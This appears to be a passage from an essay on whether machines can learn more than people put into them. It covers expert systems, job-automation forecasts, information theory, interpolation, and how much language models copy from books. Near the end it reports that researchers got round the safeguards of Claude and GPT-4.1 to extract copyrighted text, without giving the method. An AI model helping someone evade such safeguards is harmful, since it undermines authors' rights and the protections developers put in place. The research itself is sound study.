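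Many of these designs exploited oddities in the rules, and Lenat did not present them as insights into naval warfare. A hit on the crew, for instance, reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. Each morning Lenat looked through the night's results, removing heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

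Even so, nobody had told Eurisko about the crews, and no human entrant in 1981 brought anything like its tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko could find such things because the simulator showed which fleets won, much as Samuel's program had learned things Samuel did not know by playing against itself. In elementary mathematics, where it had nothing comparable to a battle, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Meta-DENDRAL and Eurisko are real exceptions to the knowledge claim, and both had a source of information besides what people told them, which MYCIN and XCON lacked.

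### The Fifth Generation and Dreyfus

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. They would store large bodies of knowledge, reason about them with logic, translate between languages and hold conversations. The engineers aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might dominate computing as a result. By the early 1990s the project had machines at the low end of its speed target, but they could not converse. Few customers wanted them, and the ministry gave the software away.

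Much of this could have been predicted from Feigenbaum's own principle. A faster engine draws conclusions from the same rules more quickly, but the systems were short of rules. That shortage was only part of the reason, because ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that special machines for logic were hard to justify.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that early successes with rules would not extend to everyday understanding. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, turned to expert systems. They wrote that beginners follow rules, but experts recognize a situation from the thousands they have encountered and see what to do. An expert asked for rules will therefore supply the ones that beginners use. They predicted that wherever people rely on this kind of understanding, no system of rules would consistently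 do as well as experienced experts, including the experts who supplied its rules.

The Dreyfus brothers' prediction about the field held up well. Expert systems remained useful for narrow jobs and never grew into anything broader. The brothers' reasons held up less evenly. They were right that much skill does not exist as rules that someone could write down, which would account for the knowledge bottleneck. But XCON became hard to maintain because DEC's products kept changing, which has little to do with intuition, and companies abandoned many working systems for organizational reasons. MYCIN matched specialists in its test, which looks like evidence against the brothers. They could answer that the specialists worked from written summaries, without seeing a patient, and so had little chance to use the intuition that, in their view, sets experts apart.

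Dreyfus thought these failures left the question open for machines that learn. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother treated neural networks as a serious alternative to rules, but doubted them for a different reason. They thought a network would generalize as people do only if it closely resembled a human brain, and perhaps only if it also had a humanlike body and human needs. Language models, which have no body, later learned from text to answer a great many everyday questions.

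### Cyc

Lenat concluded instead that AM and Eurisko had stopped because they contained too little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, including facts such as that dead people stay dead. He estimated in 1986 that it would need about 250,000 rules. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Feigenbaum argued that a system can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so people would have to enter a very large amount first. They expected Cyc to have enough by the mid-1990s to acquire most of the rest by reading.

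People were still entering knowledge into Cyc by hand after the mid-1990s. It eventually contained tens of millions of assertions, around a hundred times the original estimate, though that estimate counted rules, which are often larger than assertions. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never learned mainly by reading.

Cyc tests the belief more clearly than the Fifth Generation does, because Lenat and Feigenbaum gave their reason. They were right that a system built from rules could not get far on its own. The knowledge claim also described such systems well, since everything in them about a subject had to come from interviews and be typed in by hand. But Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong to think that any system would need hand-entered knowledge before it could learn. The programs that eventually learned by reading started with no hand-written facts about the world.

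## Forecasts of which jobs computers could do

Knowledge engineers found that specialists often could not explain their own judgements. Labour economists used this difficulty to predict which work computers would take over. They reasoned that if nobody could state the rules for a task, nobody could program a computer to do it, so people would keep that work.

### Routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why American firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They argued that modern computers, like the Jacquard loom, carry out stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. Applying this instruction claim to work, they called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line.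 A task was "nonroutine" if people did not understand its rules well enough to write them in code.

They put the idea into a formula for an economy's output, *Q*:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

*R* is routine work done by people, *C* is work done by computers, *N* is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Since *C* is added to *R*, a computer can directly replace a clerk, and clerks' pay falls as computing gets cheaper. *N* is multiplied by the rest of the formula, so cheaper routine work makes nonroutine workers more productive. If β is one half, quadrupling routine work doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output. The formula has no term for a computer doing nonroutine work.

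The model fitted the past well. Using data on job tasks from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that people began to do less routine work in the 1970s, and that the change was concentrated in industries that were computerizing quickly. They found little of this change in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. They estimated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The instruction claim was a good guide to the software of those decades because programmers wrote nearly all of it by hand.

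### Knowing more than we can tell

Under the model, a lot of work seemed safe from automation because, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." A driver cannot turn the skill of driving into a set of instructions, and studying the theory of the motor car does not replace that skill. Economists later called this Polanyi's paradox. It applies to many things that almost everybody can do. Autor and colleagues gave the examples of steering a car through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

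The argument rests on the mistaken assumption that knowledge can only reach a machine as stated rules. A bank clerk who cannot explain how to read a badly written 7 can still type in the right amount, and every typed amount gives a program a labelled example to learn from. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that a system built around a trained neural network was already reading several million cheques a day, so one of the two examples was out of date when it appeared.

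The economists had been fairly careful. They noted correctly in a footnote that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution, and they qualified their claims with "at present" and "yet". They also warned that a machine need not do a job the way a person does. Cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work, although they could not check a signature or make polite conversation.

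### The left turn

Levy and Murnane were less guarded in their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004). In a chapter called "Why People Still Matter", they wrote that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what the driver does. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) set this passage beside Google's October 2010 announcement that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

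Google's engineers built cars that could drive without first discovering the rules that human drivers follow. The cars had sensors that looked in every direction at once, and they carried detailed three-dimensional maps made in advance, which greatly simplified navigation. Levy and Murnane may well have been right about the rules, but they were wrong to assume that a computer needed them to drive.

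Someone who doubted how soon self-driving cars would arrive would have made a more accurate forecast. The self-driving cars of 2010 had a person behind the wheel, and the general public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020, at first only around Phoenix, Arizona.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, also divided work into two kinds but drew the line in a different place. They thought computers could already do almost any task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

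In "The Future of Employment", Carl Frey and Michael Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations that they felt sure about and marked each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks, or 0 if not. Dishwashers, cashiers and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, fashion designers and clergy got a 0.

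Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings related to the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled occupations, so that occupations with similar ratings would get similar scores, and converted each score *f* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 means 88 per cent. To check the model, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, the model ranked the one marked 1 higher about 89 per cent of the time. This test compared the model only with the researchers' own opinions, because the actual outcomes were not yet known in 2013.

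Finally, Frey and Osborne applied the model to all 702 occupations. They thought computers might be able to do the jobs with a probability above 70 per cent within "a decade or two". These jobs employed 47 per cent of American workers. Some results contradicted Frey and Osborne's own labels. They had marked waiters 0, for instance, but the model gave waiters a probability of 94 per cent because their ratings resembled those of occupations marked 1.

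### Creative work as a barrier

Frey and Osborne accepted that data could replace rules for driving and handwriting, but for creative work they returned to the claim that computers need explicit instructions. They thought a program could generate novelty fairly easily, and that the main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly that they can be encoded". They considered computers unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades unless engineers solved this problem. They made a similar argument about conversation, which depends on common sense that people would have to provide to the machine but find hard to articulate.

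Their own paper contains a reason to doubt this. It describes how Google improved its translation software by comparing the output with United Nations documents that people had translated, so nobody had to state what makes a translation good. Programs could learn people's taste from published stories and pictures in much the same way.

This view of creativity affected the results through the researchers' labels. The estimated probability of automation was 3.8 per cent for writers and authors and 4.7 per cent for mathematicians, against 89 per cent for technical writers, whom the researchers had labelled 1, meaning automatable. Their forecast for software was better. They suggested that programs could learn to write code from large collections of it and would probably surpass human programmers eventually.

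### Rankings after language models

Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) ranked jobs very differently. It called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person took to do it, with no loss of quality. People familiar with OpenAI's models rated tasks and work activities from O*NET, and GPT-4 rated them separately. A task counted in full if a chatbot was enough, and as half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model.

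On this measure, about 19 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. Occupations that relied on writing or programming were especially exposed. Better-paid occupations also tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers. The human raters' five most exposed occupations had all looked fairly safe in 2013:

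| Occupation | Probability of full automation (2013) | Exposure to language models (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |

The second column does not refute the first, because a model might speed up most of a writer's tasks without being able to replace the writer. But it does count against the reason for the first, which was that machines couldn't do the creative part. Once Eloundou and colleagues controlled for other measures, the two rankings were almost unrelated across all occupations, and slightly negatively correlated. They attributed this to manual work, which language models cannot do.

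### The Remote Labor Index

Exposure scores are also opinions, mostly from people who have never done the jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on work that professionals had already done. It collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent, a model equipped to use software and work through many steps, received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

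In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Some agents delivered empty files, and others delivered incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in creative work, including logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game. Frey and Osborne had expected creative work to be among the last to be automated.

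Mazeika and colleagues had tried judging the work against detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The judges could recognize acceptable work without being able to write down what made it acceptable, as Polanyi would have expected. The agents still improved. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 per cent, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

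The record rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Better models account for only part of the rise. 新智元 reports that in the July test, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Even so, anyone who took the 2.5 per cent as a sign that machines would be unable to do such open-ended work for a long time was wrong within about a year.

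### What machines can do and how many jobs go

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was a forecast of what machines would be able to do, which is also what the instruction claim is about. They wrote that they were making no attempt to estimate how many jobs computers would replace, and they left out wages, regulation and any new jobs that might appear. People often quote the figure as a forecast of job losses, and read that way it looks badly wrong so far, since American payrolls grew by about 20 million between 2013 and 2025.

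A job is more than a series of finished projects. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks at their own research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to find the context themselves, and the best two scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

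Cost matters even more for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work rank high, while nursing and general repair rank low. But robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Over the past 50 years, employment and wages fell further in jobs that robots were better able to do.

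The 2026 evidence on computer work is still thin. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both could happen whether total freelance work was growing or shrinking.

Driving is the clearest example of how a forecast about jobs can be right even when the forecast about machines behind it is wrong. Someone who agreed with Levy and Murnane in 2004 that no machine would cope with the left turn could have predicted that most professional drivers would therefore still have work in 2026. Most of them do, although machines can now make the turn.

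## What theory says about getting more out than was put in

Levy and Murnane reasoned from rules that nobody could write down. Others defend the same belief with mathematical theorems that appear to prove that no machine can put out more than it took in. These theorems are correct, but they support a forecast only with a further assumption about what "more" means or which problems the machine will meet.

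### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes in a row, each equally likely. Someone who knows where it is writes a note giving only which half of the row it is in, and a second person reads the note and names a box. Before the note, there are three bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the prize. The note leaves four boxes, or two bits, so it carries one bit of information about the prize. The box the second person names cannot carry more than one bit either, however clever they are.

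The *data-processing inequality* is the general form of this. Let X be the thing we want to know about, Y the evidence, and Z whatever somebody makes from the evidence. If X affects Z only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which counts in two ways what Y and Z together reveal about X:

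I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "once we already know". Z adds no information about X once we know Y, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

For a language model, X might be some fact about the world, Y the training data and Z the trained model. The inequality then means that the model cannot contain more information about that fact than its training data does. For example, no amount of computing can extract the winning lottery numbers of 2026 from text that ends in 2020. But the limit applies to the training data as a whole, so a model may contain more information than any single author had, or produce a conclusion that all of them missed. If the model also receives other information, such as a search result or a measurement, X affects Z by a second route and the limit rises.

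The inequality is, however, a useful warning about models that learn from their own output. If a model writes all the text on which its successor trains, with no other source of information, each generation can know at most as much about the world as the one before. Li and colleagues describe a model that judged whether chatbot replies met users' requirements and was repeatedly trained on its own verdicts. It became harsher each time and ended up rejecting nearly everything, although the replies had not changed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate the loss for a simple case in which each generation copies the frequencies it finds in N samples from the last one. Variety, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100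 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the original variety is left after 100 generations.

Both papers add that an outside check changes the result. If a signal S also influences training, the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

so S can raise it only by carrying information about X that the data lack. A laboratory measurement clearly can. It is harder to see how a proof checker fits in, because a proof checker is a short program. If the training data already contain the rules it applies, its verdicts follow from those rules, and the added term is zero. Yet models do improve by training against proof checkers. Mutual information misses this because it takes no account of the work of drawing conclusions.

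### The factors of a large number

Suppose someone secretly picks two prime numbers, each several hundred digits long, and publishes their product. Let X be the two primes and Y the product. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so Y determines X completely. If a computer later finds the primes and prints them as Z, the mutual information I(X; Z) equals I(X; Y), and by this measure the computer has added nothing. But until then only the person who picked the primes knew them, and the printout would let others read messages encrypted with the product.

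The primes were in the input only in the wide sense, meaning that they follow from it. The inequality concerns only that sense, so it cannot show that a machine will fail to prove an open conjecture from known axioms. A proof adds no information to the axioms in the wide sense, whether a machine or a mathematician finds it.

Zenil and colleagues, who also use the example of factoring, are sceptics. They forecast in their subtitle that self-improving AI is "not near" unless systems build and test explicit structures such as programs and equations. But they do not base this forecast on the inequality, which they describe as a ceiling that all methods share and that does not show which of them will find anything. They illustrate the difference between the ceiling and what a method finds with a search much like the one for the prize. A row of eight closed boxes determines where the prize is,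 so the row contains all three bits of information about its location. A person who has time to open only four boxes gets three bits if the prize turns up and one if it does not, which averages to two. Someone with time to open more boxes gets more bits on average from the same row.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, redefine information so that this work counts. They consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

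|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data after using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second, the part that stays unpredictable, is its *time-bounded entropy*. A string that just repeats 01 has very little of either. A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that gives even odds every time.

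Processing can add information for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The string contains no more information than the key for an observer with unlimited time, but almost as much as a truly random string of the same length for an observer with limited time. The order of the data matters as well. If two primes come first, anyone can predict their product by multiplying, but if the product comes first, the primes that follow look random. In the older theory, the total information is the same in either order. The proofs assume, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.

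Random-looking digits are not worth much as knowledge, so the results about structure matter more. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They soon predicted rule 15 as well as possible, but made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, because it produces patterns that move and collide in ways a model can partly learn. The three rules are equally short and take the same work to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

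The same approach applies to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess and the training procedure fit into a small program. By the older measures, the megabytes of numbers AlphaZero learned contain hardly more information than that program. Finzi and colleagues reply that for anyone without thousands of hours of computing time, having the program is very different from having the result of running it.

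Finzi and colleagues also dispute the idea that a model trained on text can learn only what went into producing the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came up with the example of a murder mystery. The writer can choose the murderer first and then scatter the clues. A reader who wants to predict the name before the detective reveals it has to reason from the clues to the culprit, which the writer never had to do. In an experiment on the same principle, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the odds that one symbol follows another. Finzi and colleagues gave a model the sequences but hid part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing odds from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data had no step for doing so.

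Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract from data, but some of that structure may be useless for a given task. In one test, models learned from chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Games with the position first are harder to predict and have higher epiplexity. Models trained on them were clearly better at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The theory explains how a machine can learn things that nobody put into it, but forecasters can't use it to predict what a given machine will learn, or when.

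### What the theorems about learning assume

*No-free-lunch* theorems seem to limit learning machines more directly. In 1996 the learning theorist David Wolpert published a proof that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. On yes-or-no questions, they get 50 per cent right. Suppose a program has learned some answers and must guess two more. The correct answers could be yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes or no–no. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one answer right on average.

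The result depends on the four staying equally likely whatever the program has already seen. Nobody could learn from experience in a world like that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people. In another version of the theorem, every learner does badly on some problem that another learner handles perfectly, but that problem may not be one that anyone will ever care about.

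Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems do not resemble a random draw from all possible ones. The chance that some program could shorten a random string by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹, yet they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of pictures, and found that networks designed for images could learn from them.

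Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, wrote that nobody should read the theorems as advocating the assumption that all problems are equally likely. But *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes an earlier passage in which Wolpert called such problems "the average case", and points out that critics who prefer a different assumption ought to justify it. That demand is fair, and philosophers since Hume have struggled to justify learning from the past at all. However, a forecaster who extrapolates from past machines already assumes that the world has regularities, and a learning machine needs the same assumption.

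Other theorems guarantee that a system will do nearly as well on new cases as it did in training. Goldblum and colleagues use a simple one, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(ln 1/P + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and P is the weight the learned rule had before training, with simpler rules getting more weight. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, δ is 5 per cent and P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is typical of a rule about 100 bits long. The square root is then about 0.06. A program that got 2 per cent of its training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 8 per cent of new ones wrong.

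This result, like the standard ones surveyed in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), assumes that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Such guarantees also depend on the set of rules the designer has the learning method consider. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that they justify a method relative to that set, and that no set works well on every problem.

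These theorems limit how badly a system can do, but not how well. If the new cases come from a different source, the guarantee no longer applies, and the system may do badly or well. The distribution claim is that it will do badly. The lack of a guarantee does not prove this, but experiments show that it is often true, as it was for the protein programs.

### Whether networks only interpolate

People often express the distribution claim by saying that networks only interpolate, meaning that they can fill in gaps between known cases but cannot go beyond them. Testing this requires a definition of "between". *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training cases. For dots on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched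 around all of them. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new case is inside the hull, and as extrapolation otherwise.

Each measurement in a dataset adds a dimension, and the more dimensions there are, the less likely a new point is to fall inside the convex hull of the existing data. Suppose a dataset records the heights of 1,000 people. The next person has about a 1 in 500 chance of being taller or shorter than all of them. If the dataset has 100 unrelated measurements of each person, the next person has about an 18 per cent chance of setting a new high or low on at least one, which is enough to put them outside the hull. An unusual combination, such as being very tall and very light, can also put someone outside, and there are far more combinations than measurements.

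If points are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion training points in 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ in 200. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in three standard collections of images. As they used more pixels, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it was negligible long before they used the whole image. They then looked at the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each image internally. When they used only 30 of these numbers, 14 per cent of the test images of handwritten digits were inside the hull, and at most 1 per cent in the other two collections. Networks classify images outside the hull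 very well, so an image's position outside it is a poor guide to whether they will succeed. By this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false of almost everything they do.

Critics can reply that this is not what they meant. If a chair is photographed every ten degrees as it turns, averaging the views at 40 and 50 degrees gives a double exposure, not the view at 45 degrees, which will usually be outside the hull. But because only the angle varies, the photographs lie along a curve, a simple example of a *manifold*, and the view at 45 degrees lies between the other two on that curve. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) suggests that networks may be interpolating on a hidden manifold with few dimensions.

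*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which credits the AI researcher François Chollet with this sense of interpolation, concludes that both sides are probably right. Most predictions are outside the hull but close to the manifold, and networks probably do badly far from it. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021), by contrast, argues that the networks really are extrapolating, because test images are a considerable distance outside the hull even when described by their features rather than their pixels.

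The critics may mean something closer to *hyperpolation*, which *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) defines as estimating in a direction in which the known cases do not vary. Drawing a chair from above after seeing it only from the side would be an example. The paper leaves open how much worse learning systems are at this.

The reply works for the chair because everybody can see what varies. The text on the internet varies in too many ways to list, so nobody can check in advance whether a new proof or program is on its manifold. A critic who waits for the result and then calls every success interpolation has predicted nothing.

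### How an imitator can beat its sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the intuition that a system trained to imitate people can at best equal them. If several experts answer the same questions and a model reproduces the mixture of their answers exactly, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them. But the model can be used in other ways, which this result does not cover.

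Suppose 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The majority of the 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, although each voter is right only 60 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if all the voters got their opinion from the same newspaper, since they are then right or wrong together. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right only about 25 per cent of the time.

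A language model can hold this kind of vote through a setting called *temperature*. The model gives a probability to each possible next move or word. At temperature 1, it chooses at random in proportion to those probabilities. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable option. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in a chess position, and the rest make a variety of mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the right move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but nearly always near zero.

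Zhang and colleagues trained models on text records of games from the chess site Lichess, without giving them the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They rated each model on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached about 1500, well above any player whose games they had seen. At temperature 1, this advantage disappeared. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if low temperature acts as a majority vote that mainly removes occasional blunders.

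The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its sources at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' choices were less varied, and they confirmed the lower variety in positions that occur often. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Players rated 1500 share more of their weaknesses, so a vote does not remove them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models.

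Abreu, Zhang and colleagues later trained a model on invented facts from 100 simulated sources, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025). The model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. It could do this because the sources' mistakes were scattered across many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually still the most common one. When sources share a misconception, a model can still do well if the people who know about a subject write about it more than those who don't.

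Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that a language model learns a whole range of possible continuations, including rare ones, and not just "the average of the internet", as people sometimes say. Lin attributes the models' bland style mostly to how companies train and set up their products. One such setting is low temperature, which lets a chess model play better than the players it learned from but can also make a chatbot's prose generic.

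Zhang and colleagues say that their models removed errors and did not find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model that always plays the most common move among its sources will never play one that none of them would have chosen. Abreu and colleagues describe another way to reach an answer that no source had. If one source knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, a model that has learned from both might give the birthplace of the book's author. That depends on whether the model has learned to combine facts or has only stored them separately.

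## How much trained networks copy and how far they generalize

To find out whether a model has only stored its training data or has learned something more general, researchers search its output for copied text. They also test it on cases chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way.

### Predicting the next word

To train a language model, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty, the loss:

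loss = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 1/2. The program then changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the loss would have been slightly smaller. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way.

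Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the label. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Companies usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Lin points out that this further training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just adding a filter on top.

A model can reduce its loss by storing text or by learning rules that predict it. For example, it can get "17 + 25 = 42" right by storing the line or by learning to add. Storing the line is enough if it appears thousands of times in the training data, but only a rule helps with a sum the model has never seen. Knowing how a model was trained therefore isn't enough to determine how much it copies.

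### Copied books

The usual test for copying is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how likely 14 models were to do this with passages from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a passage and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. The product is usually tiny, since even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

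The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several companies used for training. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized about 0.6 per cent of the passages in the collection, but the share varied greatly between books. The model had memorized practically all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words. It had memorized less than half a per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, and less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books.

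Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on novels that came out after Meta collected its training data. In one of them, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Good guessing therefore can't explain the results for *1984*.

Companies add safeguards to their commercial products, partly to stop this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They first had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized,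 because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 per cent or less of most other books.

In copyright lawsuits, authors have described language models as giant copying machines, while companies have said the models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues think both descriptions are too simple. Llama does fit the authors' description in the case of *1984*, but the companies' description is closer to the truth for most books.

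### How much a network can hold

Repeating a text does not prove that a model memorized it. A model that can calculate may correctly state the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compared each model with a reference model, which had learned from a much larger collection of text and so stood in for general knowledge of the language. For a given passage, their measure comes to

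memorized bits = max(0, log₂(p_model / p_reference))

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the whole passage. If the reference model gives it one chance in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand, the trained model has memorized about 10 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the passage just as well, the measure is zero.

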